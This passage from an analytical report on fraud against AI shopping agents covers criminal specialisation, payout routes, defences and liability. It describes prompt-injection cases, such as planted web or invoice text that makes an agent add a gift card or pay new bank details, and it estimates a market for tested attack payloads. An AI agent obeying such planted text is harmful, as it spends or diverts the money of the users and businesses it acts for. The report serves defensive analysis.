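| Agent visits sold as human views | 2025 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Stolen card or account data | 2025 | Likely by June 2026, but no loss figure | July 2026 (injection tools) |
| Gift card added to an order | September 2026 | Hypothetical case only | Not shown |
| Refund without a return | September 2026 | Hypothetical case only | Not shown |

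The table has no column for the fourth milestone because none of these investigations shows a single operation taking more than $1 million. "Not shown" means only that these sources don't document the milestone. Court records could take two or three years to appear, as they did with the older frauds.

For three of the routes, the third milestone came before anyone had documented a profit figure. In click fraud, exchange fraud and cookie stuffing, documented abuse came one or two years before the first organised operation. The running-shoe site was online six months before Muse launched. Perhaps sellers and scammers, who know the older frauds, now prepare before there is much money to take. The way people find abuse has also changed. eBay's analysts studied commissions the company had already paid, while security companies now search the web for planted text, which they can find before it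 has earned anything.

A GEO company may be closest to the fourth milestone. The provider that spoke to CCTV had 200 clients. If each bought one three-month package at the prices listed online, the provider took in between $104,000 and $953,000, or between $416,000 and $3.8 million if they all renewed for a full year. But some clients may have paid for accurate descriptions of good products, so an investigator would have to separate the false content from the honest marketing to show that such a company had made $1 million from fraud. In Dunning's case, the two sides settled a similar question by negotiation.

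## Which criminal roles will specialise

A GEO provider with 200 clients sells one part of a possible fraud and leaves its clients to run the shops, accept card payments and hide any stolen money. Criminals divided the work in older online frauds in much the same way, and researchers have measured several of the resulting trades.

### Why fraud divides into trades

Early spammers did nearly everything themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) lists what they needed: mailing lists, machines to send the email, a website, a stock of goods, a way to take payment and somebody to answer customers. By 2015 a dozen specialists might share this work. In the paper's example, a spammer who wants to sell imitation handbags on Twitter buys a batch of fake accounts. The account seller has already paid for internet addresses, phone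 numbers that receive confirmation codes, and people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A separate business supplies the handbags, takes the card payments, arranges delivery and pays the spammer a commission.

The simplest reason for this division is that it spreads fixed costs. Once an account seller has the addresses and phone numbers, it can serve more customers at little extra cost. Skills are also scarce, and somebody who writes good advertisements may not know a bank that will process payments for fake handbags. Finally, each party risks less. The handbag business pays only for sales, so it can accept thousands of spammers even if most sell nothing. The spammer has no money tied up in stock and can switch suppliers.

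Suppliers also face less legal risk because they never handle the victim's money, but they can still go to prison, as Christopher Kennedy did for only selling the cookie-stuffing service Saucekit.

Thomas and colleagues distinguish "profit centres", which take money from victims, from "support centres", which sell to other criminals. A support centre can't last without money that originally comes from a profit centre. Somebody who sells text that fools shopping agents therefore needs customers who already have a way to make money from it.

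### What the parts cost

The trade in infected computers was one of the most developed. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four services that installed customers' programs on other people's computers. Customers supplied a program and chose the countries, and the service paid affiliates to break into the computers. It could then sell each computer to several customers. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia. In six months the researchers collected more than a million copies of customers' programs, which included 12 of the 20 most common families of malicious software.

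Infected computers were a good investment at 10 to 18 cents each. ZeroAccess earned an estimated five cents a day per machine before the resellers' share, so the operators could have earned back the price in two to four days, or within about five weeks if that estimate is ten times too high.

CAPTCHA solving was cheaper still. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought solutions from eight services for $1 to $20 per thousand (*Re: CAPTCHAs*, 2010). The people who typed the answers earned as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, but by 2010 they commonly earned 75 cents and sometimes 50. One service's owner said half of his revenue was profit. The security company F5 later tried working for one of these services and earned about 40 cents per thousand, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

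Some programmers sold software that solved the puzzles automatically, but it rarely stayed useful for long. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% of the puzzles right. If workers charge 50 cents per thousand, the program has to produce 20 million correct answers before it becomes the cheaper option:

$10,000 ÷ $0.0005 = 20,000,000 correct answers, or about 67 million attempts

A website could change its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service had tried using software to solve puzzles and called it "a big waste of time".

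Much of the labour came from ordinary job sites. In *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues examined 842,199 jobs posted on Freelancer.com over seven years. In a sample of 2,000, 29% involved abuse. The most common kind was writing articles to raise a website's search ranking, usually for $2 to $4 each.

For most types of abusive work, the freelancers who bid on it made less than 5% of their offers on jobs of that type, and most of their other bids were for legitimate work. The retailers who resold what the freelancers produced were more specialised. One retailer advertised for people to create email accounts at $10 to $20 per thousand, and sold accounts for $200 per thousand on a retail website.

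Even the retailers could earn little. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, at a median price of four cents. In the months when they were active, these sellers registered an estimated 10% to 20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, but their combined revenue was only $127,000 to $459,000, an average of at most $17,000 each. Some also cheated their customers. Eight tried to deliver the same accounts twice, and about 6% of the accounts the researchers bought also ended up with another buyer.

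### The parts nobody sold

These studies covered trades already known to exist, so they may exaggerate how much of cybercrime is for sale. For a broader test in *Plug and Prey?* (2018), van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues listed 13 parts that criminals might want to buy for eight kinds of business, including click fraud. They then searched for these parts in six years of records from eight anonymous online marketplaces.

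The researchers found offers for ten of the parts, but none for customer service, which ransomware groups need because victims often don't know how to pay. They also found no scripts of the kind used in click fraud, and no code for altering a bank's website in a victim's browser.

Sales from one criminal to another came to about $8.5 million between 2011 and 2017. "Cash-out", the stage that turns a crime into money, accounted for $7.9 million (93%), while malicious software brought in only $58,000 and botnets $47,000. The FBI put ransomware income at more than $1 billion in 2016 alone, so the successful groups evidently wrote their own software or got it through other channels. Because the bestselling cash-out items were card numbers, the cash-out figure is good evidence of a strong trade in stolen cards but much weaker evidence about money laundering.

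Van Wegberg and colleagues explain the pattern with an economic theory of when firms make a product and when they buy it. People buy from strangers when the product is standard, meaning one seller's version is as good as another's. If the product has to fit a particular job, they make it themselves or find a partner they trust. A stolen card number is standard, but helping a victim pay a ransom requires continuing cooperation with whoever sent the demand.

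The study looked at anonymous marketplaces, which suit single purchases, so it missed subscriptions, affiliate programmes and many deals on forums. The pay-per-install and CAPTCHA services would hardly have shown up in its data. The study is good evidence that criminals couldn't assemble a whole business from those marketplaces, but weaker evidence that the missing parts weren't for sale anywhere.

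### Seven roles around shopping agents

In the table below, a role counts as a separate paid service if at least two unrelated sellers charge for it by the end of 2028 and people who steer agents buy it. Proof that this happened may emerge after 2028. The percentages are rough judgements based on the older trades and on what sellers already offer.

| Role | Older trade | Likely first entrants | What they would sell | Bottleneck | Chance by end of 2028 |
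|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of pages or reviews | Articles written for search engines | GEO firms | Mentions in AI answers | Space on websites that agents trust | 98% |
| Launderer | Money mules | Existing launderers | Money that is hard to trace | Supply of mules | 85% |
| Holder of merchant accounts | Card processing for spam shops | Existing processors for risky shops | The ability to accept cards | Banks' checks and delayed payouts | 70% |
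| Reseller of agent-like traffic | Bot traffic | Bot operators | Visits by the thousand | Checks on an agent's identity | 60% |
| Writer and tester of payloads (planted instructions) | Software that disguises malware | Sellers of injection tools | Text tested on named agents | Updates to the agents | 55% |
| Builder of fake shops | Ready-made scam websites | Existing fake-shop crews | Copies of real shops | Customers can build their own | 45% |
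| Affiliate who claims commission | Cookie stuffing | Coupon sites and dishonest affiliates | Software that claims credit for agents' orders | Approval by merchants | 30% |

Suppliers of pages are already in business, and the only uncertainty is how many of their customers use false content. Writing is unlikely to be their bottleneck. On Freelancer.com, where an article cost $2 to $4, buyers offered nearly $5 for a link on a moderately popular page, and one offered more than $25 for a link on a very popular one. AI has since made text even cheaper. A supplier who can place an invented vacuum review on a site that agents rely on should be able to charge far more than one who can only write it.

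Launderers also exist already, and they don't need to know that an agent was involved. The chance that they will specialise is below 98% because several payout routes, such as ordinary sales and affiliate commissions, don't require them.

Fake shops need a way to take cards, and a merchant account is harder to fake than a website. Verification raises prices in the market for social media accounts, where a Facebook account cost about 10 cents without a confirmed phone number and 45 cents to $1.50 with one. A bank asks for much more than a phone number, so an approved merchant account should cost much more too. The people who hold such accounts may prefer to offer a complete package, as the handbag business did for spammers. That would reduce the demand for separate builders of fake shops, as would AI tools that copy websites cheaply.

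Payload writers would have to keep their text working as agents change. Customers of the pay-per-install services had a similar problem with antivirus software. They disguised their programs afresh every 11 days on average, and some twice a day, using software that other people sold. This suggests that a payload writer would do better to sell a subscription than a single text.

The profit formula gives an idea of what customers might pay. Suppose a tested payload raises the attack success rate from 2% to 5%, and the other inputs stay the same as in the $3 scam. The extra income per visit is:

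(0.05 − 0.02) × 0.5 × $3 × 0.9 ≈ $0.04

One programmer offered Motoyama and colleagues his CAPTCHA software for $6,500. In the $3 scam, a buyer would need about 160,000 visits to recover that price for a payload, and the agent's developer might well fix the weakness first. If each success brought in $100, about 4,800 visits would be enough. A $150 monthly subscription to new payloads would need only about 3,700 visits a month, even in the $3 scam. But the developer could subscribe too, and train the agent to ignore each new payload.

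Sellers of bot traffic can enter this market quickly because they already have the machines and the customers, but they will have little to sell until advertisers start paying for agents' visits.

Commission fraud looks least likely to become a separate service. A dishonest affiliate can use a private method and keep the whole commission, and the companies behind agents may start to claim the commissions themselves. Saucekit is evidence against this forecast, because its customers paid for software they could have tried to write themselves. But Saucekit was on sale 13 years after Amazon launched its affiliate programme, while agents that complete purchases have had a mass audience for only a few months.

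### Who will take most of the income

Marketing agencies and existing fraud crews have an advantage because they can already collect money. Agencies invoice lawful companies, and fake-shop crews have someone who can process card payments. Neither has to explain to a customer how planted text makes money.

The older trades also suggest that the people closest to the victim's money earn the most. The 27 Twitter account sellers together made less than $500,000. Thomas and colleagues cite estimates of $12 million to $92 million for the spam programmes that sold goods to the public. The comparison is rough because those programmes had large costs and also relied on other kinds of advertising, but differences in costs are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

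Businesses that operate openly in a legal grey area can also reach more people than criminal ones. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) looked at companies that pay to have their programs bundled with other downloads. Many of these programs inserted advertisements or changed browser settings without the user's consent. Their developers paid 10 cents to $1.50 per installation, often more than criminals had paid for infected computers. The distribution networks caused more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did, though download attempts don't measure income.

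Attacking models may become a specialist role because, as agents get better at ignoring planted instructions, fewer people will be able to write instructions that work. Those people can charge more, and they could demand a share of the sales instead of a fixed fee, or run their own frauds. Public prices may also underestimate what the best of them earn. Van Wegberg and colleagues found mostly cheap, ordinary hacking tools on the anonymous marketplaces, and pointed out that the rare flaws in iPhones or the Chrome browser are traded privately.

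But scarcity helps these specialists only if customers can't get the same result more easily. At present they often can, as the false articles about the Apollo-9 wristband showed. A vacuum maker has little reason to hire an expert in attacking models when an agency can supply twenty fake reviews.

Agencies and existing crews will probably (about 80%) take more than half of the fraudulent income from steering agents through the end of 2028. That probability should fall if developers teach agents to distrust unfamiliar pages without making them worse at finding good products. It should also fall if investigators find specialists who are paid a percentage of sales, because customers would agree to that only if they couldn't easily replace the specialists.

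### Whether AI reverses specialisation

AI tools could undo some of this division of labour because they make it cheaper to produce something than to buy it. One person can now use a model to write the reviews, copy the shop and translate both. The program that rewrote failed attacks in *BrowseSafe++* already did the work that a payload tester would charge for. Sophos found fears about jobs on criminal forums, mainly for work of this kind, such as malware development and scripting.

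*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool that uses an AI agent to search a buyer's list of targets for weaknesses. If it works, the buyer no longer has to hire a hacker. The tool runs on stolen access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the owners of the keys pay the bill. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but the security company Bitsight couldn't verify this.

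That buyer still depends on other people to write the tool and steal the keys. Selling cheap access to models has become a trade of its own, and one reseller advertised the Chinese model GLM at about 5% of its official price. AI may therefore replace some suppliers while creating others.

AI may create services that criminals couldn't buy before. At a conference in June 2026, Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, described an AI call centre for criminals that works in 25 languages (Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*). This resembles the customer service that nobody offered on the anonymous marketplaces. Talking to victims used to require a partner who knew the details of the crime. Criminals can now give a model those details in a short description, so a stranger can sell the same service to many groups. Kaiser also reported that posts about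 criminal AI tools had risen from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, although the number of posts can rise without many sales.

AI is much less useful for the parts of a fraud that need somebody else's approval. It can write an application for a merchant account or a hundred vacuum reviews, but a bank still decides whether to grant the account and how long to hold the money, and a respected website still decides whether to publish the reviews. A person who works alone also carries all the legal risk. The most likely arrangement is a very small crew that writes its own text, builds its own shops and pays outsiders for bank accounts, trusted web pages and laundering.

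## Defences for purchases made by agents

Even the smallest crew needs an agent to pick its product and a payment to go through. Defences against manipulation lower the attack success rate (s) in the profit formula. Defences that act on the money lower the share of successes that pass the payment checks (q), lower the take per success (v), or raise the share the attacker loses afterwards (k).

### Keeping web text away from decisions

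An agent can be designed so that text on a web page cannot control its actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so each design limits what the agent can do.

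In a plan-then-execute design, the agent lists its steps before it opens any page. For the vacuum, it might plan to search three shops, read the product pages, choose a vacuum, ask the user and pay. A page that tells the agent to add a gift card can't add a step to the list, but it can still influence which vacuum the agent chooses. In a stricter version, the agent writes its plan as a computer program.

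Another design splits the work between two models. The first plans and can use tools such as a payment service, but never sees text from the web. The second reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores what the second model finds, and the first can use the results without reading them. For product recommendations, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using a separate model for each document and letting it return only something simple, such as yes or no.

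The remaining designs suit a shop's own chatbot. The shop can restrict it to a fixed list of actions, or the chatbot can delete the customer's message after turning it into a database search. Most of the designs trust the user's message, and a "Summarize with AI" button plants its instruction there.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the two-model design on a shopping agent. The model that read the reviews could pass on only numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list. It scored each review from 0 to 10 for relevance, and again for how strongly the review supported the product. The buying agent saw the median of each score and the number of reviews.

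The test used 500 requests in a mock shop with about 1.2 million products. The attacker tried to stop the agent from buying the product the user wanted by adding an instruction to one of its reviews. This never worked on the protected agent. The result follows from the design, because a score of 7 can't contain an instruction. But even without an attack, the unprotected agent fully satisfied only 21.8% of the requests, so the test is weak evidence of how useful a good commercial agent would remain with this protection.

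The protection also covered only the reviews. The buying agent still read the rest of the product page, so a seller could have planted an instruction in the description. A designer could reduce descriptions to fixed fields too, but would have to predict every property a shopper might ask about.

Jacob and colleagues did not try to stop reviews that are merely false, though the median gives some protection. If a vacuum has 200 genuine reviews and its maker adds 20 fake ones with top scores, the median moves only to about the 55th percentile of the genuine scores. With only 10 genuine reviews, the same 20 fakes would make the median a top score.

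The closest older counterpart to these designs is click filtering. A filter has to guess which clicks are false, whereas these designs limit what any text can make an agent do, so they don't need to recognise an attack. It isn't clear whether Muse, Grok or ChatGPT uses any of them. An agent that works through ordinary store pages needs much of the freedom these designs remove.

### Limits on sellers and amounts

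A spending limit caps v. Suppose a user expects to spend $218, the average agent order, and sets a limit of $250. An attacker can then add at most $32 to the order, which rules out the $100 gift card in Unit 42's scenario. But a limit low enough to stop the $3 licence-key scam would also stop nearly every purchase.

A list of approved sellers works better against fake shops, because the agent won't buy from a shop that isn't on it. Online advertising has an older equivalent in ads.txt, the public list of companies allowed to sell a website's advertising space. An agent that pays only through a checkout protocol already has such a list, since it can buy only from shops that have joined the protocol, but most agent orders don't go through one.

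Seller lists make shopping much less convenient. A user who wants an unusual vacuum from a small maker may find that no approved shop sells it, and a new shop may lose sales until somebody approves it. The lists also give little protection on a large marketplace, because a dishonest seller that isn't approved may trade on a marketplace that is. OpenAI expects to offer such limits in ChatGPT Wallet later. Nobody seems to have measured how much fraud these limits prevent.

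### Asking the user

Meta and OpenAI rely mainly on users to approve each purchase. 3D Secure is a similar, older check in which a bank asks an online buyer to confirm a card payment.

User approval works best when the order contains something the user can see is wrong, such as a gift card, an unfamiliar shop or a price far above what they expected. It works poorly when the agent has been steered towards a worse product, because the approval screen doesn't show the better one it passed over.

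Asking the user to approve purchases also works less well the more often it happens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Somebody who buys one vacuum a year will probably read the screen, but somebody whose agent orders groceries and birthday presents every week may soon approve everything. The user must also be available. If the agent finishes comparing products while the user is asleep, it has to wait, and the price may change.

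Many users may want this control anyway. NatWest's *Agentic payments trust will define the future*, based on the British bank's own research, found that consumers want to see and control what agents pay for. But most people who shop with AI still use it for research and comparison, according to Bain's *How card issuers and banks can avoid being shut out*. These people pay for their purchases themselves, so checks on agent payments don't apply, even when a manipulated recommendation led to the purchase.

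### One signed purchase

Several companies want to replace a tap on "approve" with a record that others can check. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, sorts the new systems by purpose. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) give agents a standard way to complete the checkout steps that people now do by hand. The card networks' systems are meant to identify the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check that Visa has approved a visiting agent, and Mastercard Agent Pay registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers.

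In outline, a signed purchase of the vacuum under AP2 would go like this:

1. The user asks for a quiet cordless vacuum, and the agent chooses one for $250.
2. The shop sends back an order with the product, the price and its own name, and signs it.
3. The user's phone displays the order. The user approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it with a secret key.
4. The agent passes the signed order, or "mandate", to the payment company.
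5. The payment company checks the signatures against public keys, and the bank charges the card.

If somebody changes $250 to $350 after step 3, the signature no longer matches and the payment company can refuse the order. The signatures therefore show that the shop offered this vacuum at this price, and that somebody with access to the user's phone accepted it. A user who won't be available to approve the order can sign conditions in advance, such as a cordless vacuum for less than $300.

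The signatures can't show why the agent chose this vacuum, so they all remain valid even if planted text influenced step 1. A fake shop can also sign an accurate description of a vacuum it will never send. Conditions signed in advance give an attacker even more freedom, because any cordless vacuum under $300 satisfies them.

The signed order is still useful in a dispute, provided it includes the original request. A record that the user asked for a quiet vacuum would help show that the agent bought the wrong one. Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift* reported that Google and Mastercard have announced a system for such records, Verifiable Intent. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* explains that the parties share only the minimum information a transaction needs, but can check the transaction's details in a dispute. This protects the user's privacy, but it may leave out the web pages the agent read,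 which are the best evidence of steering.

These systems are still in limited use. Trusted Agents' *The Grammar of Agentic Commerce* describes agent payments that the bank Santander completed with Mastercard in Europe and with Visa in Latin America. The European payment was a controlled pilot. IXOPAY's *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce* argues that no single protocol solves the whole problem, and that a shop that supports one may not see purchases made through another. The claim is plausible, though IXOPAY sells a product meant to connect the protocols. No published figures seem to show how much fraud any of these systems has prevented.

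### Which agent is visiting

American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* argues that the payments industry is repeating a mistake from the early years of online shopping, when companies raced to accept cards that sellers couldn't inspect, and fraud cost the industry billions before checks such as 3D Secure caught up. With agents, the article argues, companies are again working faster on accepting payments than on checking identity. Agents still make very few purchases, so the industry has more time than the comparison suggests.

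Outside the card networks, the main proposal is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard. An agent's developer publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request it sends to a website. The site can then check that a visitor claiming to be ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. Until now, many sites have relied on the name a bot gives, which anyone can copy.

A valid signature identifies the agent's developer but doesn't show whether the agent has just read a page of false reviews. A fraudster can also open an account with a well-known agent and use it to make dishonest purchases or refund claims. If shops admit only signed agents from large companies, smaller developers' agents may lose access.

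Identity matters more for advertising. The industry's usual rule is to remove known bots from the count before an advertiser pays, and DoubleVerify applies it to AI agents too. A website owner who wants to be paid for agent visits therefore has to pass them off as human, and a signature makes that harder if the agent's developer always uses one. But a bot with no signature can still imitate a person, as Methbot's bots did. Adalytics' findings suggest that ad verification companies don't always apply the rule well. If advertisers decide to pay for visits from shopping agents, signatures could help them keep out bots that pretend to be agents.

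### Refunds, delayed payouts and audits

A chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after a dispute, raises k. It works when the shopper notices a problem and can prove it, so it is much more useful against a shop that sends nothing than against one that sends a mediocre vacuum. Agents may weaken this defence, because people who delegate their shopping may forget what they're expecting.

Chargebacks work much better if the money hasn't left yet. Suppose a fake shop receives 20 agent orders a day at the average value of $218, and the first buyers complain on day 10. If its payment company pays out after two days, the fraudster has by then collected:

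8 days × 20 orders × $218 = $34,880

If the payment company holds a new shop's income for 21 days, the fraudster collects nothing during that time. The hold also burdens honest new shops. One with the same sales would have about $91,560 tied up by the end of the three weeks, while still paying for stock and delivery. Delayed payouts resemble the pressure once put on banks that processed cards for spam shops, which is the best supported of the earlier defences. They don't depend on how the agent was fooled, so they need little change to cover purchases made by agents.

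Commission audits need more evidence when an agent does the buying, because the delay that exposed eBay's two biggest affiliates may not appear. The agent's log would show whether it followed a reviewer's link or picked up the cookie elsewhere while browsing. However, the log belongs to the agent's developer, which might be claiming the commission itself. A shop can still hold commissions until the return period ends, which at least avoids paying them on cancelled orders like the Chiu brothers'.

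### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published joint principles for shopping by AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reported that the banks found customers enthusiastic about agents but unsure whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong.

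The banks warned in particular that agents might ask for card details and type them straight into websites, or might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The second danger could matter as much as any planted text, because the user cannot claim a chargeback if the agent pays by an irreversible method.

The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a purchase and to be more open about how agents decide. They also want an auditable record of the customer's request, the authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). If that record included the pages the agent read before paying, investigators could check many disputed orders for the same planted text. But *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato,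 2026) noted that payment companies were already pressing ahead while the banks were asking for standards.

The card networks had already set out positions that agree with much of this warning. Mastercard accepts that a payment can be technically authorised without reflecting what the user intended. Visa's *The infrastructure behind autonomy* calls for systems that define an agent's permissions, enforce them and keep a clear record. AI companies have responded mainly through their products. ChatGPT Wallet, launched seven weeks after the warning, uses substitute card numbers, which deal with the first of the two dangers the banks described.

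### Who bears the loss

In October, large American banks went further and blocked outside agents from moving money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of them now block agents that use a customer's login. Bank of America intends to keep its restrictions until it has worked out who is liable for payments an agent authorises, and it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. These restrictions apply to bank accounts, so an agent can still pay a shop by card.

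The banks have another reason to keep agents out. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, nearly half the three banks' combined earnings. The banks' concern about fraud may be sincere, but the restrictions would be profitable even if there were no fraud. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

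In November several banks also rewrote their terms. Citi now treats everything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if somebody has hacked the agent, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임*. The same report names JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo among the banks making such changes. By early December, regulators were reportedly examining these policies (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

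British law has a similar gap. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, by Arzu Abbasova of the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that makes the agent use new bank details. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment, but it can argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. A separate scheme, in force since October 2024, refunds people tricked by a fraudster into sending money. It applies only when somebody deceives "a consumer", and it isn't clear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

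Abbasova's example also shows how whether an agent exceeded its authority could depend on the permission it was given. An agent allowed to pay only existing suppliers at verified bank details clearly exceeds its authority if it pays anyone else. If the agent is allowed to choose whom to pay, it stays within its authority even when planted text determined its choice. Ordinary shopping is much closer to this second case.

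Each party has a reasonable argument for making somebody else pay. PYMNTS reported that the bank can see what an agent spent but may not see what the shopper authorised. The shopper can't inspect how the agent made its choice, and the shop may have filled an order that looked normal. The agent's developer has the fullest record and can correct every copy of the agent at once, which is a good reason for it to bear at least part of the loss. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, has asked regulators to consider technology companies' responsibility, though its members would benefit if those companies paid.

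For now, shops may carry much of the risk. IXOPAY argues that the risk falls on them by default because card-issuing banks won't share it until they can verify an agent's identity and authority. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at British online retailers. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the guidance they needed.

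The decision will also affect how hard each party tries to prevent fraud. Google had less reason to look for false clicks that advertisers never noticed, and a bank whose customers bear the loss has less reason to improve its payment checks. Terms like Citi's could therefore leave q in the profit formula higher than it needs to be. However, a bank that blocks agents altogether brings q close to zero for payments from its accounts.

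### Which payout routes remain open

| Defence | Acts on | Payout routes it hinders | Payout routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating web text | Content | Unrequested payments, gift cards, stolen data | Any route that works with false information, including fake shops |
| Approved sellers | Money | Fake shops, payments to strangers | Dishonest sellers on approved marketplaces, commission |
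| Spending limits | Money | Large unrequested payments | Small payments, ordinary sales |
| User approval | Money | Gift cards, unrequested payments | Poor products, convincing fake shops |
| Signed mandates | Money | Orders changed after approval | Any bad order the user has signed |
| Agent identity and counting rules | Visits | Agent visits sold as human views | All routes that depend on a purchase |
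| Chargebacks and delayed payouts | Money | Fake shops, counterfeits | Lawful sellers, commission, spent gift cards |
| Commission audits | Money | Affiliate commission | All other routes |

The table leaves out refunds without a return because they depend on the shop's procedure. A shop can stop them by waiting for the returned parcel before it issues a refund, but honest customers then wait longer for their money.

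A lawful seller who misleads agents with false reviews can get past every defence that acts on money, because the order and payment look normal. This seller's income would fall only if agents judged content better or if action were taken against the false reviews. Against fake shops and unrequested payments, delayed payouts and lists of approved sellers look more dependable than trying to make agents impossible to fool, because they still work after an attack has fooled the agent.

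## How quickly the attacks will industrialise

How long banks and AI companies have to build these defences depends on how fast fraud against agents grows. The older frauds offer a rough timetable, but it needs correcting because AI may speed up the fraudsters' work and because people mostly study frauds that became large.

### Five timetables

The table gives the time between milestones for the three advertising frauds and for two other frauds, paid fake reviews and card skimming. Paid fake reviews are the closest precedent for sellers who mislead agents. In card skimming, criminals plant code on a shop's website that copies card numbers as customers type them. The last column gives the time until the charges or report that made a large case public.

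| Fraud | Launch to first documented abuse | Abuse to first organised operation or service | Abuse to first $1 million | Abuse to public case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on search advertisements | 6 years (1 from 2003) | 2 years | about 4 years | 7 years |
| Cookie stuffing | 8 years | 1 year | 2 or 3 years | 6 years |
| Exchange fraud | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| Paid fake reviews | 4 years | 6 years | at most 15 years | 15 years |
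| Card skimming | about 20 years | under 1 year | at most 5 years | 5 years |

Amazon opened its marketplace to outside sellers in 2000, which gave them a reason to want good reviews there. In February 2004 a fault on its Canadian site revealed the names behind anonymous reviews and showed that some authors had praised their own books. In 2010 Todd Rutherford began selling book reviews at $99 each, and he was soon taking in $28,000 a month, the *New York Times* reported in 2012. The $1 million date comes from a case that the US Federal Trade Commission announced in February 2019 against Cure Encapsulations, a supplement seller that had paid for Amazon reviews. The settlement's $12.8 million judgment also covered false health claims, and the commission suspended nearly all of it.

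Fifteen years is a long time for such an easy fraud, and *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) helps to explain why it took that long. The study followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, and found that sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product. The fake reviews raised sales, but ratings fell again once the sellers stopped buying them. A trade like this can be very large without any one seller taking $1 million. Sellers who mislead agents may follow the same pattern, and the harm would then be widespread long before anyone could identify one big operation.

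Card skimming had an even slower start. Shops were accepting card numbers on web pages by 1995. Twenty years later, in November 2015, the Dutch researcher Willem de Groot found skimming code on about 3,500 online shops. The groups behind such code became known as Magecart. In July 2020 Gemini Advisory, a company that tracked stolen cards, estimated that one group had infected 570 shops since 2017 and could have made $7 million. It extrapolated from a partial log and a typical price per card, so the $7 million estimate deserves the same caution as the early estimates for Methbot.

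For most of those twenty years, thieves found it easier to steal card data from physical shops and copy it onto counterfeit cards. American shops began switching to chip cards in large numbers in October 2015, which made counterfeiting harder, and skimming spread in the years that followed. A workable attack can apparently go unused for two decades and then quickly become a trade once thieves lose a better option.

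### Where to start the clock

Agents have two possible launch dates. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, the first purchase feature inside a popular chatbot, in autumn 2025, and Muse, the first browser agent to place orders for a mass audience, followed in September 2026. The three advertising frauds took 5 to 11 years to get from launch to the first million. The same interval would put the first million for agents between 2030 and 2036 if counted from Instant Checkout, or between 2031 and 2037 if counted from Muse.

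The later date is a better fit for fraud that needs an agent to pay, because OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout. Neither date is an ideal fit for fraud that needs only a recommendation, because assistants were already sending many people to shops by Black Friday 2025.

The forecast depends more on whether we count from launch or from the first documented abuse. By June 2026, ChatGPT had sent shoppers to fake copies of two British retailers' websites. If the fake shops made money from those visitors, agents went from launch to first documented abuse in about a year, compared with 1 to 20 years for the older frauds. All the older frauds except fake reviews then reached $1 million within five years. At a similar pace, agent fraud would reach $1 million between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

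The abuse date is the better starting point because it leaves out the least regular stage. But nobody has shown how much the fake shops earned through ChatGPT, and if they earned almost nothing, the period being measured has not yet begun.

### Attacks that never became a trade

All five frauds in the table grew, which is why their dates are on record. A fair forecast should also account for attacks that worked in a demonstration but never spread.

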